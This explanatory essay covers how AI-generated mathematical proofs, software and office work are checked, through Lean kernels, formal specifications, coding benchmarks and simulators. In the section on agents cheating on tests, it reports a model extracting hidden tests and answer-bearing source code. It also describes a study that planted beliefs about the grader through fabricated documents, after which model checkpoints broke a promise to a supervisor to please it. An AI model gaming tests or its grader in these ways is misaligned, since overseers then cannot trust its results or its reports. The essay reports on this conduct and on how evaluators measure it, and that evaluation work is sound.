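Mathematicians usually leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. A proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, has to account for every step. For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even can start by writing them as 2*j* and 2*k*, where *j* and *k* are whole numbers. Their sum is 2*j* + 2*k*, which equals 2(*j* + *k*) by the rule for taking out a common factor. This is 2 times a whole number, so it is even. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rule it relies on.

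The kernel checks every proof the same way, whether a person or an AI model wrote it. A model can make many failed attempts, and the kernel will reject any wrong step. Readers therefore need to trust only the kernel, which is short enough for experts to read. They can also check the proof with several kernels written by different people, since the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

The Ethereum Foundation explains that Lean's kernel accepts an axiom without proof. A proof can therefore pass the kernel's check by assuming the hard part as an axiom. Such an axiom is easy to spot, because Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem and most mathematics in Lean relies on the same three standard ones.

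Proof checkers are most useful for long proofs, where people miss errors. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, but a referee's questions exposed a serious gap that took about a year to repair. In 2026, Claude turned the 129-page proof into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, according to *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026). That is about 100,000 lines per page, partly because Lean also needs proofs of the earlier results that Wiles could cite.

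### New proofs from late 2026

AI systems have also written Lean versions of new proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. The conjecture can be explained using a map whose towns are to be coloured. Each road has a rule by which the colour of the town at one end determines the colour of the town at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by trying each colour for one town and following the roads. The conjecture is that when the best colouring obeys about 99% of the rules and there are enough colours, finding one that obeys even 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in the class NP. One consequence is that for many optimization problems, even slightly better approximations than the standard ones are NP-hard to find.

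Lean checked the proof before mathematicians understood it. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of OpenAI's new proofs had yet been understood by any human. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards the proof that Lean had checked. She found the paper nearly impossible to read without AI help, and found its central construction completely new and bizarre.

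The proof took the AI little time. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says the company began training the model on 28 August, and the paper is dated 23 September. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result in the release took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. By comparison, the mathematician Dor Minzer had spent seven years on related problems, according to 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). He and two students had proved a weaker result, and they wrote it up in three days when they heard that OpenAI might publish first.

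In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. It implies that for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the company's system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean has checked this proof too, and experts had gone through it and understood it within the month, as Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*

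On 2 December, Anthropic published Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that every linear transformation of a finite-dimensional complex space leaves some line in place, as a spinning globe does its axis. The problem is whether something similar holds in a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles. Every bounded linear transformation would have to map some closed subspace, other than the whole space and the zero point, into itself. Claude's five-page paper constructs a transformation that maps no such subspace into itself.

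Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation. The Lean version is only 3,753 lines long. In an outside audit on 6 December, *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself ran it through three separate kernels, and all of them accepted it. Two preprints from 2023 had argued that no such transformation exists. The checked counterexample contradicts both, so both are wrong, even if nobody has found their mistakes.

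The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, is much harder to understand. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, or more than 250,000 pages (Harrison Dupré, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, 2026). Six checkers have accepted it, but Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that nobody can yet explain why the argument works. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, has no understanding of it either, but is more confident in it than in any other proof he has come across.

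### Programs that meet a specification

A proof checker can also verify software, once somebody has written down exactly what the software must do. Consider a program that sorts a list of numbers. We might specify that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. But a program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. So we add that the output must contain the same items as the input. Even then, we have to count repeats. If the input is 3, 1, 3, the output 1, 3 is in order and contains the same two values, but it has lost a 3. The full specification is:

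- No number in the output is smaller than the one before it.
- Every number appears in the output exactly as many times as in the input.

Suppose a sorting program starts with an empty list and inserts the numbers one at a time, each in its proper place. To prove it correct, we show that the empty list is in order, and that each insertion keeps the list in order and adds exactly one copy of the new number. These two facts cover lists of every length, while a test suite can check only some lists.

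The specification still allows some bad programs. It doesn't limit running time, so a program could try every possible order until it found the right one. With 20 numbers, that could take 77 years at a billion orders a second. If a shop adapts the program to sort its customers by surname, the specification also doesn't determine which of two Smiths comes first.

Many of the rules that matter in software are unwritten. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work. For example, an online shop might let a customer use the same discount code twice. Nothing crashes, so automated tools rarely detect such bugs, and a proof can't rule them out until someone thinks of the rule they break.

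### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Until recently, this kind of proof took too much work for most projects. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, some of which it had to fix before it could complete the proof.

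The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for 239 of the project's test programs, that any input under 64 megabytes leads to a normal exit, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Testing could not cover all these inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits.

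The proofs run to 180 million lines according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), and a billion according to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026). At either length, the project would be pointless if people had to read them.

The new proofs establish less than seL4's, which shows that the system does what its specification requires. They show only that the libraries don't fail in certain ways, so an image library could turn every photograph upside down and still pass. They also cover only code that the test programs run, in a single thread, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip and Linux. Still, memory errors cause many serious security holes, and ruling them out for 123 libraries would once have been far too expensive.

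Theorem's *lf-lean* is further evidence that proofs are taking less human work. AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq, another proof checker, into Lean, and verified the translations. People spent about two days on it. Theorem estimates that doing it by hand would have taken 2.75 person-years, roughly 300 times as long, though the company has an interest in showing a large speedup.

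### Bugs that a proof doesn't cover

Verified software can still fail in parts the proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes feeding random inputs to a version of the compression library zlib that came with a Lean proof. The inputs exposed a buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers can often exploit. The fault was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need to run, and the proof didn't cover it.

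A similar dispute arose over cryptography in February 2026. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) followed up on its earlier report of five vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, a company known for formally verified code. Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, stressing the need to be precise about what formal verification guarantees and saying the company was revising its documentation. Customers need that precision because "formally verified" may describe a whole product or one part of it.

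The assumptions behind a proof can be substantial. The Ethereum Foundation examined the Lean proofs for SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The proofs make the normal assumption that Lean's kernel is sound. They also assume that SP1 handles memory consistently and that the mechanism connecting its separately verified parts is correct. A fault in the memory handling or the connecting mechanism could let a wrong result through.

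AI can write the specification as well as the proof, but then people have to check the specification. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked a Claude model to formalize some of the company's code. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests fixing bugs. Tolmach and Klaus call this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't establish that the code is correct. If the model gets a function's purpose wrong, it can write that error into the specification and then prove that the code matches. They conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification and to the choice of model and assumptions.

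### Search guided by a score

In many design problems there is no single correct answer, but a program can measure how good each attempt is. AlphaEvolve, the Google system from 2025 mentioned earlier, uses such a measurement to search for better solutions:

1. A language model proposes changes to a program that produces a solution.
2. A computer runs the changed program.
3. A scoring program measures the result.
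4. The system keeps the best programs and gives some of them to the model as the starting point for further changes.

One of AlphaEvolve's results concerns the maximum number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions, the maximum is 12. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres until AlphaEvolve found one with 593. A computer can check all 175,528 pairs of spheres in the new arrangement for overlap in less than a second.

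This check proves that 593 spheres fit, but it doesn't prove that 594 can't. At the time, mathematicians had shown only that the number couldn't exceed 868. A score can confirm that a design is better than the previous best, but showing that no better design exists requires a proof.

Like reinforcement learning, the method needs an automatic score because most attempts don't help, so it has to evaluate a great many. Judging 10,000 programs at ten minutes each would take a person about ten months of full-time work. The score also has to detect small improvements reliably, because the search builds on them.

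A search that needs fewer attempts can use slower checks. ShinkaEvolve, a successor from the company Sakana AI, needed only about 150 attempts to improve slightly on AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 circles into a square. A person spending ten minutes on each attempt could judge them all in 25 hours. If other problems allow the same reduction in attempts, this kind of search could extend to designs that need a slow simulation or some expert judgement.

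A search can also exploit weaknesses in the score. When Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in 2025, it sometimes found loopholes in the scoring programs instead of real solutions. For example, if a curve must stay above zero everywhere but the scoring program checks only a thousand points, the search may find a curve that dips below zero between them. This is called reward hacking, and the remedy is a stricter scoring program, such as one that also bounds the curve between the points.

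### Whether the statement says what people meant

Mathematicians face the same problem when they translate a question into Lean. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, proved the Lean version of a question by Paul Erdős about writing whole numbers as sums of powers. The Lean version left out a condition that made the question hard, as Erdős had in some of his papers. Aristotle's proof was correct, but it solved a much easier problem. Apparently nobody had noticed the omission until then.

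Novaknown reports that about 38 of the 290 Lean files in OpenAI's October release, or 13%, did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted one of these files would be misled.

A proof is easier to trust if somebody else wrote the statement first. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a reviewed definition of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge began, so he and Claude couldn't have made the problem easier by accident. Someone who doubts the result can read that definition and the few others it depends on, and let the checkers verify the 17.4 million lines.

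Auditors can also change a statement to see whether the proof fails when it should. For the invariant subspace problem, Go Check Yourself removed the requirement that the subspace be closed. This makes the theorem false, because every transformation leaves some non-closed subspace in place. Lean rejected the proof once the statement was changed. The audit also confirmed that the statement was about Hilbert spaces. A proof about the more general Banach spaces would not have been new, because Per Enflo and Charles Read had already found counterexamples there in the 1980s.

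How much people must check therefore depends on the length of the statement, not the proof. For a theorem, the statement may be a few lines plus definitions that other mathematicians have already reviewed. For an operating system or a bank's payment software, it could be thousands of lines long and take a lot of work to review. Theorem's textbook project could verify its translations automatically only because both versions were in formal languages. When the original is an English sentence or a customer's unwritten idea, a person has to judge whether the formal version matches it.

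### Whether the result is new and worth having

A proof checker also can't determine whether a result is new. According to Novaknown, 14 of 32 AI solutions to Erdős problems that Tao has tracked had already appeared in earlier papers. AI can help search for earlier work, but a human expert may still have to recognise an old result in different notation.

Understanding a proof takes much longer than checking it. If a specialist needed a week to understand each of the 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release, the whole release would take about 14 years. Some of the manuscripts also lacked a computer check. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", and 虎嗅网 reports that a sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts and correct 14 the day after the release.

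Mathematicians can use a result without understanding its proof. A computer scientist, for example, can now rely on the Unique Games Conjecture to show that another problem is hard without reading the conjecture's proof. But mathematicians also read proofs to find methods they can use elsewhere. *Reseña de «Is AI the end of math as we know it?»* (Alonso, 2026) summarises an essay in which Jordana Cepelewicz suggests that mathematicians may become interpreters and curators of what AI produces. OpenAI plans to fund workshops on understanding the major results. Moshkovitz thinks there is a lot to learn from the new proof but still suspects a more natural one exists.

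## What automated tests miss in software and office work

Few software projects have a specification exact enough for a formal proof, so programmers mostly rely on tests. Many published scores for coding agents also come from tests. The best-known benchmark of this kind, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 problems that people reported in open-source projects. The agent receives the project as it was before the problem was fixed, and its change counts as a success if it passes the tests.

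A maintainer deciding whether to merge the same change would also check that it is readable, fits the rest of the project and doesn't break anything else.

### Changes that pass the tests but not the review

In March 2026, METR reported on a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents. The maintainers came from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, and the pull requests covered 95 of its problems. The agents used five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Of the pull requests, 265 had passed the tests. METR also included 31 that had failed, to see whether the tests were rejecting good work.

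The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had really merged. They didn't know which changes came from people, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones. METR therefore divided each agent's merge rate by 68%, so that an agent as good as the human contributors would score 100%. On average, the test score was 34.9 percentage points above the merge rate before this adjustment and 24.2 points above it afterwards. Those gaps imply averages of roughly:

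| | Pass the tests | Maintainers would merge | Merge rate after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written changes | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Agents' changes | 58% | 23% | 34% |

Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. The size of the gap is uncertain because 47 changes are too few to estimate the human rate precisely. The gap would be about 15 points if the true rate were 54% and about 29 points if it were 80%.

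Maintainers gave one of three main reasons for rejecting a change: it didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. How often each reason came up varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes failed to solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, more of the changes were faulted only for poor code, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models.

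Even when METR also counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, agents' scores were only about half of their test scores. This suggests that most objections weren't about minor style problems, which a maintainer could fix in minutes.

METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the quality complaints. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. METR found weak evidence that test scores were rising faster than merge rates, but that evidence mostly disappeared when it looked only at models that were the best available at release.

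### How FrontierCode grades a change

These models are now more than a year old. The best recent evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. It tries to measure directly whether a maintainer would merge an agent's change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how more than 20 open-source developers built the first version from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the developer wrote a list of criteria, and the grader checks them in several ways:

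| Question | How the grader answers it |
|---|---|
| Does the change solve the problem? | It runs the developer's tests. If the agent chose different names or wording, an AI model can adapt the tests first. |
| Would the agent's own tests have caught the problem? | It runs them on the old code, where they must fail. |
| Does the change leave unrelated code alone? | It checks which files changed and by how much. |
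| Does the project still build and follow its formatting rules? | It runs the project's own commands. |
| Is the code well designed and readable? | An AI reviewer compares it with a written criterion. |

Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

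In one task, the agent must send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 did this for the first line of each long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first lines will go there. The developer had made this problem a blocker.

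Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a good programmer would infer without being told. For example, if the user reports a bug and similar code nearby has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% in November, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026).

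The 49.1% is an average score, not the share of changes maintainers would merge. Changes that fail any blocker score zero and the others score at most 100%, so at least 49.1% must have cleared every blocker. If those changes scored 80% on average, the share would be 61%. The tasks are also harder than METR's, where a typical human repair changed about 17 lines, so we can't tell how much of the old gap newer models have closed.

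Stricter criteria reveal differences between models that looser ones miss. On the previous version of FrontierCode, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 44.2%. On the new, stricter version, they scored 45.5% and 17.7%.

### Whether this makes maintainers' judgement automatic

FrontierCode works like an answer key. The 150 tasks in its first version took at least 6,000 hours to write, an average of at least 40 hours each. If a task is attempted 200 times, that comes to about 12 minutes of the developer's time per attempt. This makes sense for a benchmark or for training, but not for an ordinary pull request, which nobody will attempt again and which a maintainer might review in half an hour.

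But some of the checks would work on ordinary projects. Any team can automatically run an agent's new tests on the old code and reject them if they pass, because those tests would not have caught the bug. Limiting which files an agent may edit also takes little effort. The design criteria are harder to reuse because they depend on the particular change.

It is also uncertain how closely the grader matches maintainers' decisions. The developers looked for weaknesses by trying to get good scores with deliberately bad solutions and checking that valid but unusual ones would pass. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer wrong verdicts than on SWE-Bench Pro, an older benchmark, but this figure comes from Cognition's own analysis of agents' attempts. A better test would have other maintainers review the same changes without seeing the scores, as METR did.

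FrontierCode's criteria may well be stricter than those of real maintainers. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's audits kept finding cases that the originals had overlooked. An AI agent found a security hole in one of the originals. FrontierCode seems to measure what maintainers would want if they had 40 hours to think about a change, which is a useful standard, but most human code doesn't meet it.

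### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also reject correct work. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests OpenAI examined rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). METR's maintainers had found tests that rejected correct solutions in only one of the 27 problems they checked for this fault, but with so small a sample, the true share could be as high as about 19%.

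OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Software first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and that review put the number at 249.

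OpenAI sorted the faults into four groups:

- The tests demand details that the instructions never mentioned. For example, they might accept only the error message "File not found" when "No such file" would do just as well.
- The instructions leave out a requirement that the agent couldn't reasonably guess.
- The instructions point towards the wrong behaviour.
- The tests check too little, so an incomplete solution passes.

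The first three faults lower an agent's score, while the last, weak tests, raises it. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, which leaves about 25% with faults that should make a correct solution fail. An agent that solved everything else would score about 75%, but the best score had reached 80.3%. Some models must therefore have passed tasks they should have failed. They may have guessed what the tests required or memorized the original code during training.

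A benchmark's average score can be accurate even when its tests make mistakes, because wrongly rejected solutions and wrongly accepted ones can cancel out. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, and the tests reject 10% of correct solutions and accept 15% of wrong ones. Six correct solutions fail and six wrong ones pass, so the agent still scores 60%, although 12 of the 100 verdicts are wrong. That might not matter to someone comparing models, but a team that merges whatever passes would merge six faulty changes.

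### Agents that cheat on the test

Agents also sometimes pass tests by cheating, which is known as reward hacking. METR (2026) found this in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In one task, the model submitted unfinished work with code that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Keeping tests hidden normally prevents an agent from tailoring its work to them, but not if the agent can access them. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

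The cheating made the results almost impossible to interpret. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended on how METR counted the attempts in which it caught the model cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours |
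| Left out | 71 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a reliable measure of what the model can do. The lowest follows METR's usual rule, but even its accuracy depends on how well METR can spot cheating.

Training may encourage this behaviour. A model that tries to please the grader and one that tries to do what its user wants will act alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing, so it is hard to tell them apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate them. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They proceeded in three steps:

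1. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They also generated a matching set with these preferences reversed.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set, so that the two copies held opposite beliefs about the grader.
3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and completing the task.

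The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

| | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% |
| Later version | 87% | 9% |

The later version was much more sensitive to what it believed about the grader. Without any of the documents, it already broke the promise about as often as in the 87% case. The documents changed its behaviour mainly when they led it to believe honesty would be rewarded, which suggests its honesty depended largely on what it expected the grader to reward.

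Across 14 coding tests in which the documents concerned harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, later versions also sided increasingly with the grader over users or developers, on average. The results changed much less when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and EU law.

These were unreleased versions of a model from 2025, and safety training might have changed the result. OpenAI's later models may behave differently. But if training has this effect more generally, passing a test is weaker evidence about the parts of the work that the test doesn't cover. Højmark and colleagues also point out that adding more situations to the training may not help, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will do well in those too.

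### People as judges of office work

Office work rarely comes with automated tests. A program can check that the columns of a budget add up, but not whether a client would pay for an advertisement. The main benchmarks for this work therefore use people to judge the results.

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, covers tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts from the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and decide whether one is better. OpenAI chose the industries that contribute most to the US economy. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls this choice a mistake, because the effects of AI are concentrated in a few fields and many tasks don't justify paying for the best models.

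*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) tests AI agents on whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The benchmark contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

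Human evaluation is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale Labs, built an AI judge to see whether it could take over. The judge could open the files in professional software and inspect them. The developers adjusted it until its average score for four older models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%, then tried it on two newer models. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results:

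| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but accepted two to three times as much of the newer models' work as people did. One project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry to notice this, and current agents are weak at operating 3D software.

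GDPval has a similar but milder problem. OpenAI's automatic grader agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another, and OpenAI says the grader can't fully replace them.

### Progress without an automatic verdict

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% by the following summer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026. Over those 13 months, the number of acceptable projects rose from six to about 99 out of 240.

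Verifier's law implies slower progress here than on coding problems with tests. The SWE-Bench Pro score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Because the benchmarks start at such different levels, we can compare them by the odds of success (successes divided by failures). The odds rose by about 38% a month on SWE-Bench Pro and about 29% a month on the Remote Labor Index. Two benchmarks are too few to be conclusive, especially when one has so many broken tasks, but the difference is small enough to be evidence against the idea that AI improves quickly only where a program can check the answer.

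Part of the rise came from better set-ups. For the summer results, the evaluators gave agents more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project, and gave Fable 5 a larger budget than its rivals. They also added an AI critic, which inspected each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. This feedback improved the work. The agents in METR's merge study never had a chance to revise theirs.

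Newer models made a large difference too. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%, half of Fable 5.2's score. But if developers trained these models on similar projects, using rubrics and AI judges, the models still had automatic verdicts in training, though less accurate ones. The rise would then show that agents can learn from imperfect verdicts, rather than that they can do without them.

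The choice of judge also affects which model looks best. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Opus 5.5 is still slightly ahead of Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval that uses an AI judge. On AA-Briefcase, another test of office work, Fable 5.2 meets more of the written requirements, but Opus 5.5 narrowly wins when a judge compares their work directly. The written requirements evidently leave out some of what makes one piece of work preferable to another.

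Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most office jobs, because the client has already written a brief and collected the files. Epoch AI has argued for having people judge agents on tasks from their own jobs, and tried this with three tasks its staff had done. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports a later trial on real tasks at Epoch AI, in which none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

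A client using an agent that succeeds on 41.3% of projects still has to find out which results are acceptable. Suppose each project would take a freelancer 11.5 hours, the client needs an hour to inspect the agent's attempt, and a freelancer redoes every project that fails. Leaving aside the time to check the freelancer's work, each project then takes an average of 7.8 hours of human work, about a third less than without the agent. At the 2.5% success rate of 2025, the average would have been 12.2 hours, more than without the agent. Even at 41.3%, the agent saves no time if the inspection takes five hours.

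## How far simulation can replace physical testing

An expert can judge a floor plan by looking at it, but a drug, an alloy or a computer chip is harder to judge from its design, because what matters is how it behaves once made. A simulator predicts that behaviour from the design. If the predictions are accurate enough, an agent can try thousands of designs overnight and learn which ones work. Otherwise it has to wait for a laboratory or a factory to make and test them.

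### When to trust a simulator

Consider a program that predicts how far a car travels while braking. It uses the formula

*d* = *v*² / (2*μg*)

Here *v* is the car's speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *μ* is the grip between the tyres and the road. At 50 km/h on dry asphalt, where *μ* is about 0.7, the car stops in 14 metres. Whether we should trust the program depends on four things:

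- **Known laws.** The formula follows from the laws of motion and friction, so it also works for speeds at which nobody has tested this car. At 100 km/h, the car needs 56 metres.
- **Measured inputs.** Somebody has to measure the grip. On ice, *μ* is about 0.1 and the car needs 98 metres from 50 km/h, seven times as far as on dry asphalt.
- **Use within the tested range.** At high speed in heavy rain, tyres can float on a film of water, and the formula no longer describes what happens.
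- **Regular comparison with real outcomes.** Tyres wear out, so somebody should occasionally brake a real car and measure the distance.

Other simulators use patterns learned from data instead of physical laws. Suppose we train a model on 10,000 recorded stops on dry city streets. It might predict the next stop better than the formula, because it can pick up the effects of worn brakes and slow drivers. But the recordings include no stops on ice, so they give the model no basis for predicting one.

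Learned models can be excellent when they have plenty of data and frequent checks. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Rémi Lam and colleagues, 2023) describes a model, trained on decades of weather records, that beat the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. Forecasters can check such a model's predictions against the real weather every day. Few other fields have so many past cases or such quick feedback.

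### Chips

Chip designers have some of the most reliable simulators, partly because manufacturers work to make chips match the simulations. A chip consists of logic gates, each of which turns ones and zeros into a one or a zero by a fixed rule, and a logic simulator applies the same rules. For a small part of the chip, such as a circuit that adds two numbers, a formal proof can also cover every possible input.

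Even so, most chips now need a second manufacturing run. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on chips reported first-silicon success, meaning the first manufactured version was good enough for production. The figure was 14.4% in 2024. Historically, it was around 30%, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*.

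These figures come from a survey by Siemens EDA, which sells verification tools. The 320 participants came from chip projects, and processors and AI accelerators were especially well represented. The survey changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so the fall since then is more certain than the fall from 30%.

A chip can fail even when every part has passed its checks. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) explains that faults increasingly come from interactions between hardware, software, power and security, which different teams may have verified separately. Suppose a chip has 100 such interactions, each with an independent 98% chance of being right. The chip then has a 13% chance of working first time. With 150 interactions, the chance falls to 5%. The study doesn't establish that growth in interactions caused the decline, but the success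 rate can be low even when simulators are accurate.

Engineers also can't simulate a whole chip for long. If a chip runs at two billion cycles a second and the simulator runs at 1,000, one second of operation takes 23 days to simulate. Special hardware that imitates the chip at a million cycles a second cuts this to about half an hour. A fault that appears only after an hour of heavy use may still go unnoticed until somebody runs the real chip. Engineers therefore use simulation to remove most faults before manufacture, then test the first chips to find the rest.

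### Proteins that attach to a target

Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body. Researchers can now design new proteins, called binders, to do this. Simulating the physics of how a protein folds is usually too slow, so they use models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which was trained on structures measured in laboratories.

AlphaFold's predictions are accurate enough to be useful but not to settle every question. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared them with experimental data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, and found substantial errors in about 10% of the highest-confidence predictions.

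Researchers check a binder by using such a model to predict how it and its target fit together. *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026) notes that the model's confidence scores correlate with success in the laboratory and have become a standard check. One of the paper's criteria is that the predicted binder must differ from the designed one by less than two ångströms, or two ten-billionths of a metre.

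A high score is weaker evidence if the design software searched for designs that score well, because of the risk of reward hacking. Studies also use different filters and definitions of success, which makes their scores hard to compare. *ProtDBench* (2026) addresses this by testing design methods on the same ten targets, with the same criteria and 24 hours of computing. But researchers still have to make and test the proteins to find out whether they bind.

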